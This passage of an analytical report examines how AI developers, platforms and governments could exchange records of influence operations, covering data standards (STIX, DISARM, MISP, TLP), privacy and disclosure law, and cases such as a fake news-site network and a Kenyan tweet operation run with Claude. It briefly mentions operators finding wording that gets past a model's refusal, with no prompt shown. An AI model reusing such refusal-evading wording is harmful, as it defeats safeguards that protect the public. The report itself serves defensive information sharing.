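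OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* indicates what a fuller test would include. It sets out 21 kinds of exchange, each with requirements for the sender and the recipient. DISINFOX's data model uses four of them: attack patterns, intrusion sets, locations and threat actors. Developers and platforms would also need several of the others, especially indicators, sightings, confidence and markings.

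The missing confidence field is already a problem in the howitzer record in *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence*. The record lists the actor as "Russia" and its type as "nation-state", but the paper describes the media that spread the story only as Russian-affiliated. A program that counted state operations would include this one without marking the attribution as uncertain.

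The same paper acknowledges that 118 incidents is a small set and that the mapping is minimal. DISINFOX also doesn't support TAXII, the standard protocol for sending STIX between organisations, so each recipient needs a custom connector.

### DISARM in MISP

MISP is another open-source platform for sharing threat information. Its users record "events" and attach entries from ready-made libraries, which MISP calls galaxies. According to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, an analyst can share an attached entry along with the event or keep it on the organisation's own server. A company could therefore add a tentative DISARM code without sending it to anyone.

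In June 2026 MISP listed four DISARM galaxies, containing 298 techniques, 139 countermeasures, 94 ways of detecting operations and 33 types of actor. Each technique can link to countermeasures that might block it and to methods that might detect it. T0002, for instance, has five links to countermeasures.

Version 1.6.1 of DISARM has 391 techniques, so MISP's copy, which has 93 fewer, probably predates version 1.6. The DISARM Project's November 2024 copy of the techniques file still has T0009, months after its removal from the STIX file. An analyst entering the Malaysia case might not find T0146 Account Asset and might choose an older code instead. MISP also still offers a galaxy of 61 techniques from AMITT, DISARM's predecessor, which a newcomer could easily pick by mistake.

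T0002's identifier in MISP differs from both of those in the STIX files. Its code and name are the same in all three files, which is another reason to match on the code.

### Two attempts to add what STIX lacks

Several groups have noticed that STIX has no object for a news outlet or a story. The most ambitious response is DAD-CDM, an OASIS project to extend STIX. It began in 2023 as the Defending Against Disinformation Common Data Model and has since replaced "Disinformation" with "Deception" in its name. OASIS (2023) announced that the project would build on STIX and DISARM and leave analysts to decide what counts as disinformation.

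DAD-CDM doesn't appear to have published a finished standard. The most specific account of its work is *Expanding STIX*, a draft conference proposal that OASIS circulated for comment in August 2025 in its *RSA 2026 Panel Proposal on STIX Extensions*. The draft describes three new objects, for channels, media outlets and narratives, and calls the extensions "production-ready". It also promises schema files and guides for OpenCTI and MISP. Because the draft was a pitch to a conference committee, it is weak evidence that any of this was ready.

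OASIS said at the launch that the data model would help people identify "AI-empowered attacks", and DAD-CDM promises on its project page to provide data sets for defending against them. The conference proposal is about following AI-generated content from one platform to another. That would help a platform, but neither the launch statement nor the proposal mentions recording what an AI model did for the operators, how autonomously it worked or what it refused to do. The 13 organisations that led and funded the project at its launch included Debunk.org, the DISARM Foundation and Filigran, the company behind OpenCTI, but no major AI developer or large social media platform, which may explain why those details are missing.

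*The Influence Operation Ontology* is a smaller effort from the same two universities as DISINFOX. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate to each other. *The Influence Operation Ontology (IOO)* (2025) has 12 kinds in three groups:

- **Threat:** incident, attack pattern, campaign and threat actor
- **Channel:** user account, channel and message
- **Social:** cyber persona, community, narrative, event and location

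DISARM codes go under attack pattern. A cyber persona is the identity that somebody presents online. Separating it from the user account is useful because one invented reporter may have accounts on four services. A record could describe the reporter once and link all four accounts to that description.

The ontology's field for reach belongs to a channel and accepts any text, so one analyst could enter "large" and another "20,000 followers". Its incidents, attack patterns, channels and messages have no field for AI use. The 2025 text is a working version that its creators had not yet formally verified. The ontology also encodes an incident as a STIX incident, whereas DISINFOX uses an intrusion set. These two projects come from the same universities and still differ, so companies that have never worked together probably will too, unless somebody writes down a rule.

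### Do two records describe the same operation?

Once two organisations have records in the same format, their software can search for matches. When DAD-CDM launched, Stephen Campbell of the DISARM Foundation gave two examples of what STIX would make possible, OASIS reported. An analyst might learn that somebody else had already investigated a fake Facebook account, or that behaviours strongly resembled a state's earlier interference in elections. Software can match accounts far more reliably than behaviour.

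Suppose an AI developer's record has 12 DISARM codes, a platform's has 10, and 7 codes are in both. A common measure of overlap divides the shared codes by all the different codes in the two records:

7 / (12 + 10 − 7) = 7 / 15 = 0.47

An overlap of almost half sounds like a strong match. But suppose the seven shared codes cover things like fake accounts, invented personas and a focus on one country, and that 80% of all operations use each of them. If operators chose techniques independently, the chance that an unrelated operation used all seven would be:

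0.8⁷ = 0.21

In a collection of 118 unrelated incidents, about 25 would share all seven codes with the developer's record. The real number would probably be higher because these techniques tend to occur together.

It helps to give rare techniques more weight. One way is to weight each code by the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the share of operations that use it. A code found in 80% of operations then gets a weight of 0.32, one found in 10% gets 3.32, and one found in 2% gets 5.64. Suppose that 10% of operations use each of the eight codes that appear in only one of the two records. If all seven shared codes are common, the weighted overlap is:

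(7 × 0.32) / (7 × 0.32 + 8 × 3.32) = 0.08

If two of the seven are rare ones, found in 2% of operations, it becomes:

(5 × 0.32 + 2 × 5.64) / (5 × 0.32 + 2 × 5.64 + 8 × 3.32) = 0.33

The plain overlap is 0.47 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a match on fake accounts from a match on something unusual.

The weights depend on the quality of the data. In a set of 118 incidents, a technique with a 2% share appears only two or three times, so a single coding mistake would change its weight noticeably. A code may also be rare only because analysts overlook it or because it is new. Rare techniques that appear in two operations may point to a common supplier. BBS sold access to its platform, so two of its customers could share several unusual techniques without knowing of each other.

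A shared indicator can settle much more. Suppose a database is so large that a randomly chosen record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of describing the same operation as the developer's. Finding the seven common codes in it multiplies the odds by about 5 at most (1 / 0.21), which raises the probability to roughly 0.5%. Now suppose that the two records instead share a domain. If half of all records of the same operation would include that domain, and only 1 in 100,000 unrelated records would, the odds go up by a factor of 50,000:

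(1 / 999) × 50,000 ≈ 50 to 1, or 98%

These figures are invented, but the difference is so large that moderate changes to them wouldn't alter the conclusion. Sánchez González and colleagues suggest correlating incidents by their shared techniques or target countries. The DISINFOX records contain no domains or accounts, so analysts have little else to use.

However, the domain has to belong to the operators. Malaysia Pulse copied articles from CGTN. If an analyst listed CGTN's domain as an indicator, the record would match every other case in which somebody linked to CGTN. A link shortener, or a server that hosts thousands of unrelated sites, would cause the same problem. Each indicator therefore needs a note on whether the operators owned it, hired it or only copied from it. It also needs the dates when they used it, because somebody else may register the domain later.

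## Deciding what to disclose and to whom

A developer could send the STIX record of the Malaysia case to hundreds of organisations within seconds and couldn't get it back. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand which parts each recipient should get.

| Part of the report | What a recipient gains | What disclosure risks | Widest sensible audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISARM codes and AI fields | Counts across cases, ideas about what to look for | Little, unless a rare combination points to one person | Public |
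| Domains and public accounts | A way to find and remove the rest of the network | Operators abandon them; a real user ends up on the list | Public for clear cases, partners for doubtful ones |
| Account data, such as email and internet addresses | Matches with the recipient's own users | Suspicion of people who share an address or a VPN | Companies that can match it |
| Prompts and outputs | Evidence of intent, text to search for | Exposure of private conversations; a recipe for other operators | Short extracts for the public |
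| Victims' identities | A chance to warn or protect them | A repeat of the original harm | The victims and whoever can protect them |
| Suspects' identities | A lead to the client | Ruin for somebody innocent | Companies in public if the evidence is strong, individuals rarely |
| Detection methods | The same detection on another service | Operators learn what to avoid | A few investigators |

Anthropic already divides its hacking data in roughly this way. Guru and colleagues anonymised the 832 accounts before publishing the techniques those accounts used, while the company shares indicators and investigative findings with partners in government and industry.

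Prompts are the hardest item to decide on. If an operator found wording that got past a model's refusal, other developers need to see it so that they can test their own models, but publishing it would also give it to other operators.

### Personal data and political opinions in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, including email addresses and usually account names and internet addresses. It gives rights to the person who ran the accounts of Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center, but not to Clark herself. American companies also have to comply when they offer services to people in the EU.

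A company needs a legal basis for sharing such data, and most would probably rely on "legitimate interests". They would have to show that the purpose is legitimate, that it requires the data, and that the person's interests don't outweigh it. Sending X a list of fake X accounts would probably pass this test, but adding the operators' full payment histories probably wouldn't, because X can find the accounts without them.

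Political opinions get stronger protection. The GDPR prohibits using data that reveal them unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one. A company might argue that the person had "manifestly made public" the opinion, or rely on a law that permits the use for reasons of substantial public interest. A hired operator's posts may reveal nothing about the operator's own politics, but if a list of pro-Kremlin accounts includes a pensioner in Leipzig who simply agrees with the Kremlin, it records that person's political opinions.

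In January 2022, the Belgian data protection authority fined EU DisinfoLab €2,700 and one of its researchers €1,200 over a 2018 study of tweets about a French political scandal. The researchers had sorted more than 3,300 accounts by political leaning and put raw data online without replacing the account names with pseudonyms. These fines were small, but a large company could be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

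Companies can reduce the exposure by sharing hashes of email addresses. A hash is a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address. A platform can hash its own users' addresses and look for matches without learning anyone else's address. But a matching hash identifies somebody, so the GDPR still applies.

### May an American developer share prompts?

The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, generally prohibits providers of communication or remote computing services from disclosing the contents of users' communications, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains. It's not settled whether the Act covers conversations with an AI model.

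*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the Act covers chatbot conversations. For over 20 years, American courts have accepted that data passing between a browser and a website is an electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as contents, and by the same reasoning, both the prompts and the model's replies are contents. A federal agent cited the Act in an application for a warrant to OpenAI, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may just have reused a template. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that a panel of lawyers thought the Act likely covers many chatbots.

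Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* takes a contrary view, pointing out that chatbot companies' terms give them broad discretion to disclose chats and that email is much better protected. But the article is about legal privilege, and a company's terms of service can't override a statute. The terms matter mainly because the Act allows disclosure with a user's consent, and a company could argue that users consented when they signed up. Pfefferkorn's reading seems stronger, so a cautious developer should assume that the Act applies.

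Paraphrasing a prompt wouldn't get around the Act, because "contents" includes information about a message's substance or meaning. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely describe prompts in their public reports, so their lawyers presumably think that the Act doesn't apply or that an exception does. One possible exception, in the text published by Justia (2002), allows disclosures needed to protect "the rights or property of the provider". A developer could use it to warn others about banned users who keep returning to its own models. The exception fits less well if the disclosure helps only X. When the operators have posted the text publicly, the developer can avoid the problem by sending X a link to the post.

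According to PolicyRisk, providers may give account data and other non-content records to "non-governmental persons", but they need an exception, such as consent, an emergency or legal process, to give them to an American agency. So OpenAI could send a suspect's sign-in addresses to Meta more easily than to the FBI. The Act's definition of a governmental entity covers only American bodies, so it wouldn't stop OpenAI from volunteering those records to a foreign ministry, though the GDPR or the company's own policy might.

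In an emergency, a provider can also give authorities the contents if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay (FindLaw). The request from Radio Lengo Songo's operators to name real people as militants might have met this condition if Anthropic had believed that the security forces were about to act.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

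The US has a law that removes most of these obstacles for information about hacking. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" despite any other law, which would include the Stored Communications Act. It also protects them from lawsuits and exempts the exchanges from antitrust law. In return, according to the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2023), companies must remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat. Recipients must comply with any lawful restrictions the sender sets.

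The Act is in force in early December 2026, but its current extension runs only until 11 December, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Act expired on 30 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, 2025), and Congress has since revived it for short periods. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a push to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill.

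It's unclear how much the 2025 lapse mattered. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) cites one security executive who said that some organisations had stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned. Computer Weekly reported that the effect appeared limited. Both could be true if a few firms with cautious lawyers stopped sharing and the rest continued.

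Renewing the Act would change little for influence operations, because the Act hardly covers them. The U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions* (2024) limits a "cybersecurity threat" to actions that may harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the information on it. It also excludes anything that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Malaysia Pulse published misleading articles without breaking into a computer. A fake persona on X often violates only X's terms.

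Operations that include hacking fall partly under the Act. If the people behind Operation Ghostwriter used one domain to steal passwords and another to publish a false story, the Act would cover the first domain and probably not the second. Whether it covers the million artificial views in the Malaysia case is arguable. The views would have falsified a number stored on X's systems, which a lawyer could call harm to the integrity of information, but X could equally treat them as a breach of its terms. A developer shouldn't rely on an untested argument like that.

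### Defamation and competition law

Companies have no rights under the GDPR, but they can sue for defamation. If Anthropic were wrong that LKM Company ran the fake news sites, the firm could claim damages for lost business. The risk varies by country. In the US, a private claimant generally has to show that the statement was false and that the publisher was at least careless about it. In England, the publisher has to prove that the statement was true or establish another defence, such as public interest.

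A private message to one platform can be defamatory too, though English and American law often protect good-faith communications between parties with a shared interest in the subject. Sending a name to three partners would still do less damage than publishing it. The record should keep the wording of the original attribution, because a recipient who changes "linked to" to "run by" is making a new and stronger claim.

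Competition law matters because AI developers are each other's rivals. They can exchange domains and techniques with little risk as long as each decides for itself how to act on them. If they agreed that anyone on a shared list would lose access to all their models, a regulator could treat the agreement as a group boycott. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns, partly because such information is technical, unlike prices or business plans. The same reasoning should apply to a list of fake news sites, although the 2015 Act's exemption does not cover such a list. Developers should therefore leave customer numbers and revenue out of the records they share.

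### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams mark how far a recipient may pass something on with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. Version 2.0, from 2022, has five labels:

- TLP:RED is only for the individuals who receive it.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT may circulate within the recipient's organisation, among people who need it.
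- TLP:AMBER may also go to that organisation's clients, again if they need it.
- TLP:GREEN may go to the wider community of defenders, but not through public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR may go to anyone.

Different parts of one record can have different labels. For the Malaysia case, the developer could mark the DISARM codes CLEAR and the operators' email addresses RED. STIX supports this, but version 2.1 came out before TLP 2.0, so its built-in labels follow the older TLP version. They use "white" instead of CLEAR and have no equivalent of AMBER+STRICT. Two organisations need to agree on how to encode the new labels, or a program may ignore an important one.

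TLP is a convention with no legal force of its own. The 2015 Act obliges recipients to respect the sender's restrictions on an indicator of hacking, but a sender sharing information about a fake news site has to rely on a contract or on trust.

Traffic Light Protocol labels control only who sees the information, so a recipient who keeps it secret can still reveal the investigation by acting on it. If an analyst at X suspends one account from an AMBER list, the operators may notice and abandon the other 300. A second set of labels, the Permissible Actions Protocol, covers whether recipients may do anything the operators could detect. MISP users can attach both kinds of label to an event.

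### Three tiers for the fake news network

Different recipients could do different things with the case of GTG-54002, LKM Company's network of about 70 invented news sites. Anthropic published a sample of the domains and X accounts, along with the identifier of the single hosting deployment behind all the sites. It offered the full list separately, but didn't state who could have it or on what conditions.

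Here is one way to divide the material into tiers. The labels are a suggestion.

| Tier | Material | Label | What recipients could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Description, DISARM codes, sample of domains and X accounts | CLEAR | Journalists could check whether they had cited one of the outlets |
| Trusted partners | All the domains, the 320 or more X accounts, the hosting identifier | AMBER+STRICT at first | X and the hosting company could find and remove the rest of the network |
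| Authorities | Evidence about LKM and its possible customers | RED | French investigators could ask a court for LKM's invoices |

The public tier is enough to warn readers, but not to check Anthropic's conclusions about the network as a whole. For example, Anthropic describes a heavy focus on the Democratic Republic of Congo, but counts only 318 articles about it, less than 4% of the 8,913 total. Its other evidence is better. Most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first weeks had ties to Congo, and the outlet covering Congo was the most popular at the time. A researcher would need the full list, not just the sample, to recount the articles and followers.

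Partners could do the most to stop the network. X could look for other accounts that signed in from the same devices. The hosting company could search for the identifier and find sites that Anthropic had missed or that the operators added later. Search engines could use the list of domains, since the operators wrote the articles partly to raise the sites' rankings. Other AI developers could check whether anyone had pasted the domains into their models, and keep the sites out of their chatbots' answers.

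Independent researchers also belong among the partners. Anthropic found the Radio Lengo Songo operation after a tip from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, which also confirmed the identities of the people involved. Sharing only among technology companies would have excluded the researchers who discovered the case.

The main open question in the case is who paid for the articles. Only an authority could compel LKM to reveal that, but it has to be the right one. The articles about Congo typically supported its government, for instance on its tensions with Rwanda. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work, but it couldn't identify the customers either. If it sent its evidence to Congo's government, it might be informing a customer, while Rwanda's government could present an unproven suspicion as proof. France is the obvious choice because it has jurisdiction over LKM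 and less of a stake in the conflict.

The authorities shouldn't automatically receive everything that the partners do. X needs the list of 320 accounts to find the rest, but a prosecutor who wants to know who paid LKM doesn't need it, and some of the accounts may belong to real people.

### Exposure and secrecy

Publishing a case can show its operators how they were caught. LKM's staff would have noticed the ban on their Claude account, but they may not have known what gave them away. Now they know that shared hosting connected their sites, and that 70 supposedly independent newsrooms looked coordinated when they published the same story within three minutes. Next time they could use separate hosts and add random delays. Anthropic could have given the hosting identifier to partners first and published it a month or two later, after the partners had used it, and it may well have done so.

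However, operators who learn from a disclosure would still need new domains, new accounts and time to rebuild their search rankings. Exposure may also frighten off customers, who hire a firm like LKM partly to stay hidden.

Publishing a report can also advertise the operation it describes. Most of the network's articles drew little visible response, so Anthropic's report may bring some of the sites more readers than they ever had. A live link from a well-known company's website could also improve their search rankings. Anthropic avoided this by "defanging" the addresses, which means writing them so that they can't be clicked. Operators may also show a report to their clients as proof of their influence. The people behind Dark Clark claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so they would very likely publicize a Category Five rating.

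A less obvious risk of withholding the accounts behind a report is that outsiders can't check its claims. In 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research project, launched Hamilton 68, a dashboard that followed about 600 Twitter accounts it linked to Russian influence. Journalists cited the dashboard widely, although the Alliance didn't publish the list of accounts. Twitter's staff worked out which accounts were on it and thought many belonged to ordinary people, according to internal emails published in 2023. The Alliance replied that it had always said some were real users who amplified Russian messages, and that journalists had ignored this. Without the list, outsiders couldn't determine at the time who was right.

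EU DisinfoLab got into trouble for publishing its data and the Alliance for keeping its list secret, so neither approach works well for lists of accounts. A better solution is to let two or three independent researchers examine the full list in confidence, then publish whether they agree with it and how many entries they would remove. The developer could also publish a hash of the file on the day of the report. If it released the list a year later, anyone could confirm that it hadn't been changed.

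Detection methods are the best candidates for long-term secrecy, because outsiders can judge an attribution without knowing how the operation was first detected. Anthropic, for example, says it built detections around the behaviour of several operations but doesn't describe those detections.

### Innocent users and dissidents

A shared pattern can catch many more innocent people than operators. Suppose a developer tells a platform with 10 million users to look for a certain pattern of posting, and that 500 of those users work for the operation. The pattern catches 80% of the operators and only 0.01% of everyone else:

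operators flagged: 500 × 0.8 = 400

others flagged: 9,999,500 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,000

About 71% of the flagged accounts would belong to ordinary users, even though the pattern flags only one ordinary user in 10,000. Recipients should therefore review accounts that match and never suspend them automatically.

Dissidents are especially likely to resemble operators on paper. The operators in Anthropic's Iranian case used VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but anybody who wants to use Claude from inside Iran has to do something similar. A dissident who fears arrest may also write political posts under a false name and ask a model to disguise their style. If the developer mistakes a dissident for an operator and gives the account data to a government, or to a partner that passes it on to one, the dissident could be imprisoned.

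The same goes for victims. The MEK operators impersonated a real activist and built profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Of the people who read a public report, only the Iranian security services would benefit from those names. The developer should contact the victims privately if it can do so safely, and leave out any detail that would identify them, including the activist's channel.

Publishing exact prompts poses a less obvious danger. Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI can find the one account that entered a particular prompt, it can probably list every account that did. Police could copy a prompt from a published report and request such a list, which might include journalists who had tried the prompt out of curiosity. OpenAI requires requests to identify accounts unambiguously, which should prevent this while the policy lasts. Google once accepted similar warrants for everyone near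 a crime scene, and they came to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US.

People whose accounts are banned by mistake have some ways to appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic let banned users ask for a review. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms such as X to give reasons for a suspension and to handle complaints, and users can then turn to an independent dispute body. The GDPR also gives people a right to have false data about them corrected. But they can only use that right if they know the data exists, and a company can delay telling them if doing so would seriously undermine an investigation.

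A successful appeal restores one account at one company, but everyone who received the record still has a copy. If X has suspended the same person because of the developer's list, the person has to appeal separately to X and may never learn why they were suspended. Each record should therefore include a contact for disputes and a date after which recipients delete the personal data. The developer should keep a list of everyone it sent the record to, and send them all a correction if the record turns out to be wrong. If the developer marks the STIX object as revoked, recipients' software can remove the entry automatically.

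This works only if the developer knows who has the record. Under TLP:GREEN, recipients may pass it to organisations the developer has never heard of, so the developer should never share the names of individual suspects under that label.

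## Getting developers, platforms and governments to exchange reports

In May 2023 the EU and the US agreed on a common standard for exchanging information about FIMI, consisting of DISARM, STIX and OpenCTI. The joint paper that announced the agreement, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council's *Foreign information manipulation and interference in third countries*, is ambiguous about how far the standard had been put into use. It describes the standard as one that both sides "are now using", but says that sharing will be more efficient and detailed "when fully operational".

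The EEAS has kept using the standard. Its first report on FIMI threats, in February 2023, applied DISARM to 100 incidents, and the EEAS encoded all 540 incidents from 2025 in STIX. This is probably the largest regular use of DISARM, but it happens mostly inside one organisation. The public reports contain totals and case studies but not the underlying records. Neither the EU nor the US seems to have published how many records it sent the other.

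The US has since closed or cut back most of the offices that could have sent any:

| Office | Work on foreign influence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Exposed foreign propaganda and worked with allies | Congress let its mandate lapse in December 2024; the State Department closed its successor in April 2025 |
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigated covert operations and passed tips to platforms | The attorney general disbanded it in February 2025 |
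| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Helped election officials deal with false claims | The agency put the staff responsible on leave in February 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the director of national intelligence | Combined the findings of the intelligence agencies | The director announced deep cuts in August 2025 |

In September 2025 the State Department also ended its agreements with European governments on a joint approach to foreign disinformation.

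DISARM and STIX work just as well without these offices, but someone still needs to have information to put into them. In 2020, for example, Facebook found Peace Data, a fake news site linked to the Internet Research Agency, after a tip from the FBI. The FBI didn't need a common standard to send that tip, and a standard can't replace the people who sent it.

### European governments and researchers

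Most of the remaining exchange between governments is European. The EEAS's review of its work in 2025 lists a report on African Initiative, a Russian news agency active in Africa, produced jointly with the French agency VIGINUM and the British Foreign Office (EEAS, 2026). The EEAS also monitored Moldova's parliamentary election together with Poland, Romania and the Netherlands, with help from G7 countries and the Moldovan authorities.

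EU institutions and member states have had the Rapid Alert System for routine warnings since 2019. The EEAS describes workshops for the system's analysts but doesn't give the number of alerts or records. One aim of the workshops was to develop "standardised and interoperable methodologies", and a joint event with NATO had a similar purpose. So two years after the EU adopted a standard, apparently not all of its member states were using it.

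Civil society groups have a separate exchange, the FIMI-ISAC. The term ISAC comes from cybersecurity, where banks and other industries run information sharing and analysis centres to warn each other about attacks. The EEAS dates the FIMI-ISAC to 2024 and describes it as "evolving towards a mature, autonomous coordination mechanism" with support from an EEAS task force, which suggests that it is not yet mature or autonomous. Its members, such as Debunk.org and Alliance4Europe, have published joint findings on elections. The number of coded records they send each other is not public. AI developers and platforms don't belong to the FIMI-ISAC, so it receives their evidence only if somebody passes it on.

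A few research groups have tried the full standard on their own cases. EDMO BELUX's *OpenCTI-coded case studies of FIMI campaigns targeting Belgium and Luxembourg* covers five, including pro-Russian posts on Telegram and the Chinese "Paperwall" network of websites. The group wanted to show that encoding incidents reveals links between them. Five cases are enough to learn the tools, but finding many links requires a much larger collection.

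### The EU Code of Conduct on Disinformation

The EU's *2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) is the closest platforms have come to promising a shared list of techniques. Measure 14.3 requires signatories to agree on a list of manipulative techniques, publish it and update it every year. Commitment 16 requires them to tell each other about influence operations that cross platforms and to report how many actions resulted.

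The Code's text refers to DISARM by its old name, AMITT. The DISARM Foundation joined in July 2025. The signatories' own list has only 12 items, each much broader than a DISARM technique. Four of them correspond to DISARM version 1.6.1 roughly like this:

| Item on the signatories' list | Closest DISARM techniques | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inauthentic accounts or botnets | T0146 Account Asset; T0143.002 Fabricated Persona | DISARM separates the account from the invented identity |
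| Inauthentic pages, groups, chat groups, fora or domains | T0098.001 Create Inauthentic News Sites; T0152.004 Website Asset; others for groups and channels | DISARM has a code for each kind of asset |
| Account hijacking or impersonation | T0143.003 Impersonated Persona; a separate technique for hijacking | One item covers two different actions |
| Coordinated mass reporting of opposing content | T0124.001 Report Non-Violative Opposing Content | Hardly any |

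A program could convert DISARM codes into the 12 items but not the reverse, because an item like "account hijacking or impersonation" doesn't specify which of the two happened. An AI developer that sends a report to a platform should therefore use DISARM codes and let the platform convert them.

Meta's *Facebook Report March 2026* (2026) shows how little the Code's reports reveal about techniques. Meta dates the list of techniques to the last quarter of 2022 and mentions no later update. The reporting form has a field for the number of instances of each technique. For a network in Poland, Meta instead entered what it had removed, which was 55 Facebook accounts, 36 Pages and 23 Groups. It named five techniques for all the networks it reported together, so readers can't tell how often the operators used any of them. It left the field for views empty.

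Meta also gave no figure for actions that resulted from sharing between signatories, citing "technical limitations in attribution and aggregation". Elsewhere in the same document, Meta attributes the removal of about 29,000 accounts to its work with the Global Signal Exchange, which deals with scams, so it can evidently count the results of some exchanges. The missing figure doesn't mean that sharing between signatories led to no action, since Meta attends weekly meetings of the Code's task force and writes that many of its takedowns began with information from others.

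The Code has become somewhat stricter. Since July 2025 it has been part of the Digital Services Act framework, and regulators can use it as a benchmark for whether a large platform complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months, and independent auditors check them once a year. Other signatories report yearly. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok filed reports in March 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have signed.

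Companies can still leave the code, and an EU official told Euronews (2025) that the Commission "cannot force them to stay in". Twitter, now X, left in May 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* (2025), which counted 42 signatories in February 2025. Some new signatories have joined since, including the French climate group QuotaClimat. Torrente (2026), in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, announced in October that the group had signed at the Commission's invitation.

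The companies that stayed in the Code have dropped many of their commitments. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) counts 855 commitments in 2022 and 586 in 2025, a fall of 31%. The fact-checking chapter lost the most, 64%, and the EFCSN's *Statement on Platforms’ Reduced Commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) criticised Google, YouTube and LinkedIn for abandoning that chapter completely. The chapter that covers the list of techniques and the exchange of information fell only from 47 commitments to 42, so the parts of the Code that matter most for shared reports have largely survived, except on X.

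### A tip from OpenAI to Anthropic

AI developers exchange information mostly through direct contacts. The Kenyan operation GTG-54004 is one of the few cases where such an exchange has been described publicly. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to ChatGPT. Anthropic then looked for suspicious political activity in Kenya among its own users and found one account, run by one person.

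In several sessions, Claude delivered the operator's batches of 50 tweets in a small interactive page with a button for copying them all. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election and targeted the politician Rigathi Gachagua and former president Uhuru Kenyatta.

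The same person advertised Kenyan retail brands in the same way, under the names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer", and turned one promotion into a series of seemingly spontaneous tweets with a link in every fifth one. This suggests the person was a marketer for hire, and Anthropic notes that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to push a message. Anthropic found no government involvement and couldn't identify a client, though it considers a connection to the ruling coalition plausible. The operation is rated Category One because the tweets didn't spread beyond the fake accounts and some local influencers on one platform. Anthropic banned the account and built a detection for the pattern.

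Without the tip, Anthropic might easily have missed something this small. It found seven of the nine influence operations in its September report through its own detection systems or investigations. It learned of the other two from OpenAI's tip and from INPACT's tip about Radio Lengo Songo. The report covers only notable cases, so outside tips could be more or less common among the cases it leaves out.

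Neither company has published what the tip contained, how long Anthropic's search took or whether Anthropic told OpenAI what it found. Anthropic writes that it shared indicators from its influence cases with platforms and other partners, but doesn't say how many received them or what they did with them. With those details, other developers could judge whether such tips are worth their time.

DISARM codes would hardly have helped Anthropic find the account, because they fit too many users, but they would have been useful afterwards. If OpenAI and Anthropic had each coded their half of the case and given it a common reference number, a researcher could see whether the operator worked differently on ChatGPT and Claude.

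### Two wider schemes for AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. The Forum concentrates on severe risks to public safety and national security, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and doesn't name influence operations. If an influence operator found a new way around a model's refusals, a member could probably share it as a vulnerability, but a list of 70 fake news sites would be hard to fit under the agreement.

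The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes an AI information sharing and analysis centre under the Department of Homeland Security. The centre would spread warnings about threats to AI security among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals. The proposal doesn't cover influence operations, and the administration is unlikely to add them, since the same plan calls for the standards agency NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risks.

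That leaves arrangements between pairs of companies. Meta describes exchanging information on influence operations with "selected industry peers", through secure channels and under legal agreements. These safeguards are sensible for personal data, but a new AI developer without such agreements won't get the information. In 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology similarly complained that platforms' safety teams often work in isolation and can't share information with others who face the same problem.

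### The sender pays and others benefit

OpenAI gained little from its tip about Kenya because it had already caught the user. A full report takes much more work than a tip, and nearly all of its benefit goes to other companies.

Suppose that preparing one case for sharing takes a company 40 hours and saves each of five other companies 15 hours of investigation. The report saves 75 hours in total, which makes it worth writing for the group, but the company that wrote it gets none of that saving. If all six companies share one case a year, each spends 40 hours and saves 75, a net gain of 35. A company that reads the other five reports and writes none gains the full 75. If all six companies therefore decide not to write, there are no reports to read and each loses the 35 hours it would have gained by sharing.

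One solution is to let only contributors read the reports. A company would then gain 35 hours if it contributed and none if it didn't. Agreements between pairs of companies work roughly this way, which probably explains why they are common. But this shuts out small companies and researchers, who may have little to contribute but could use the information well. An exchange could admit them without a contribution, or accept other kinds, such as checking a sample of someone else's codes.

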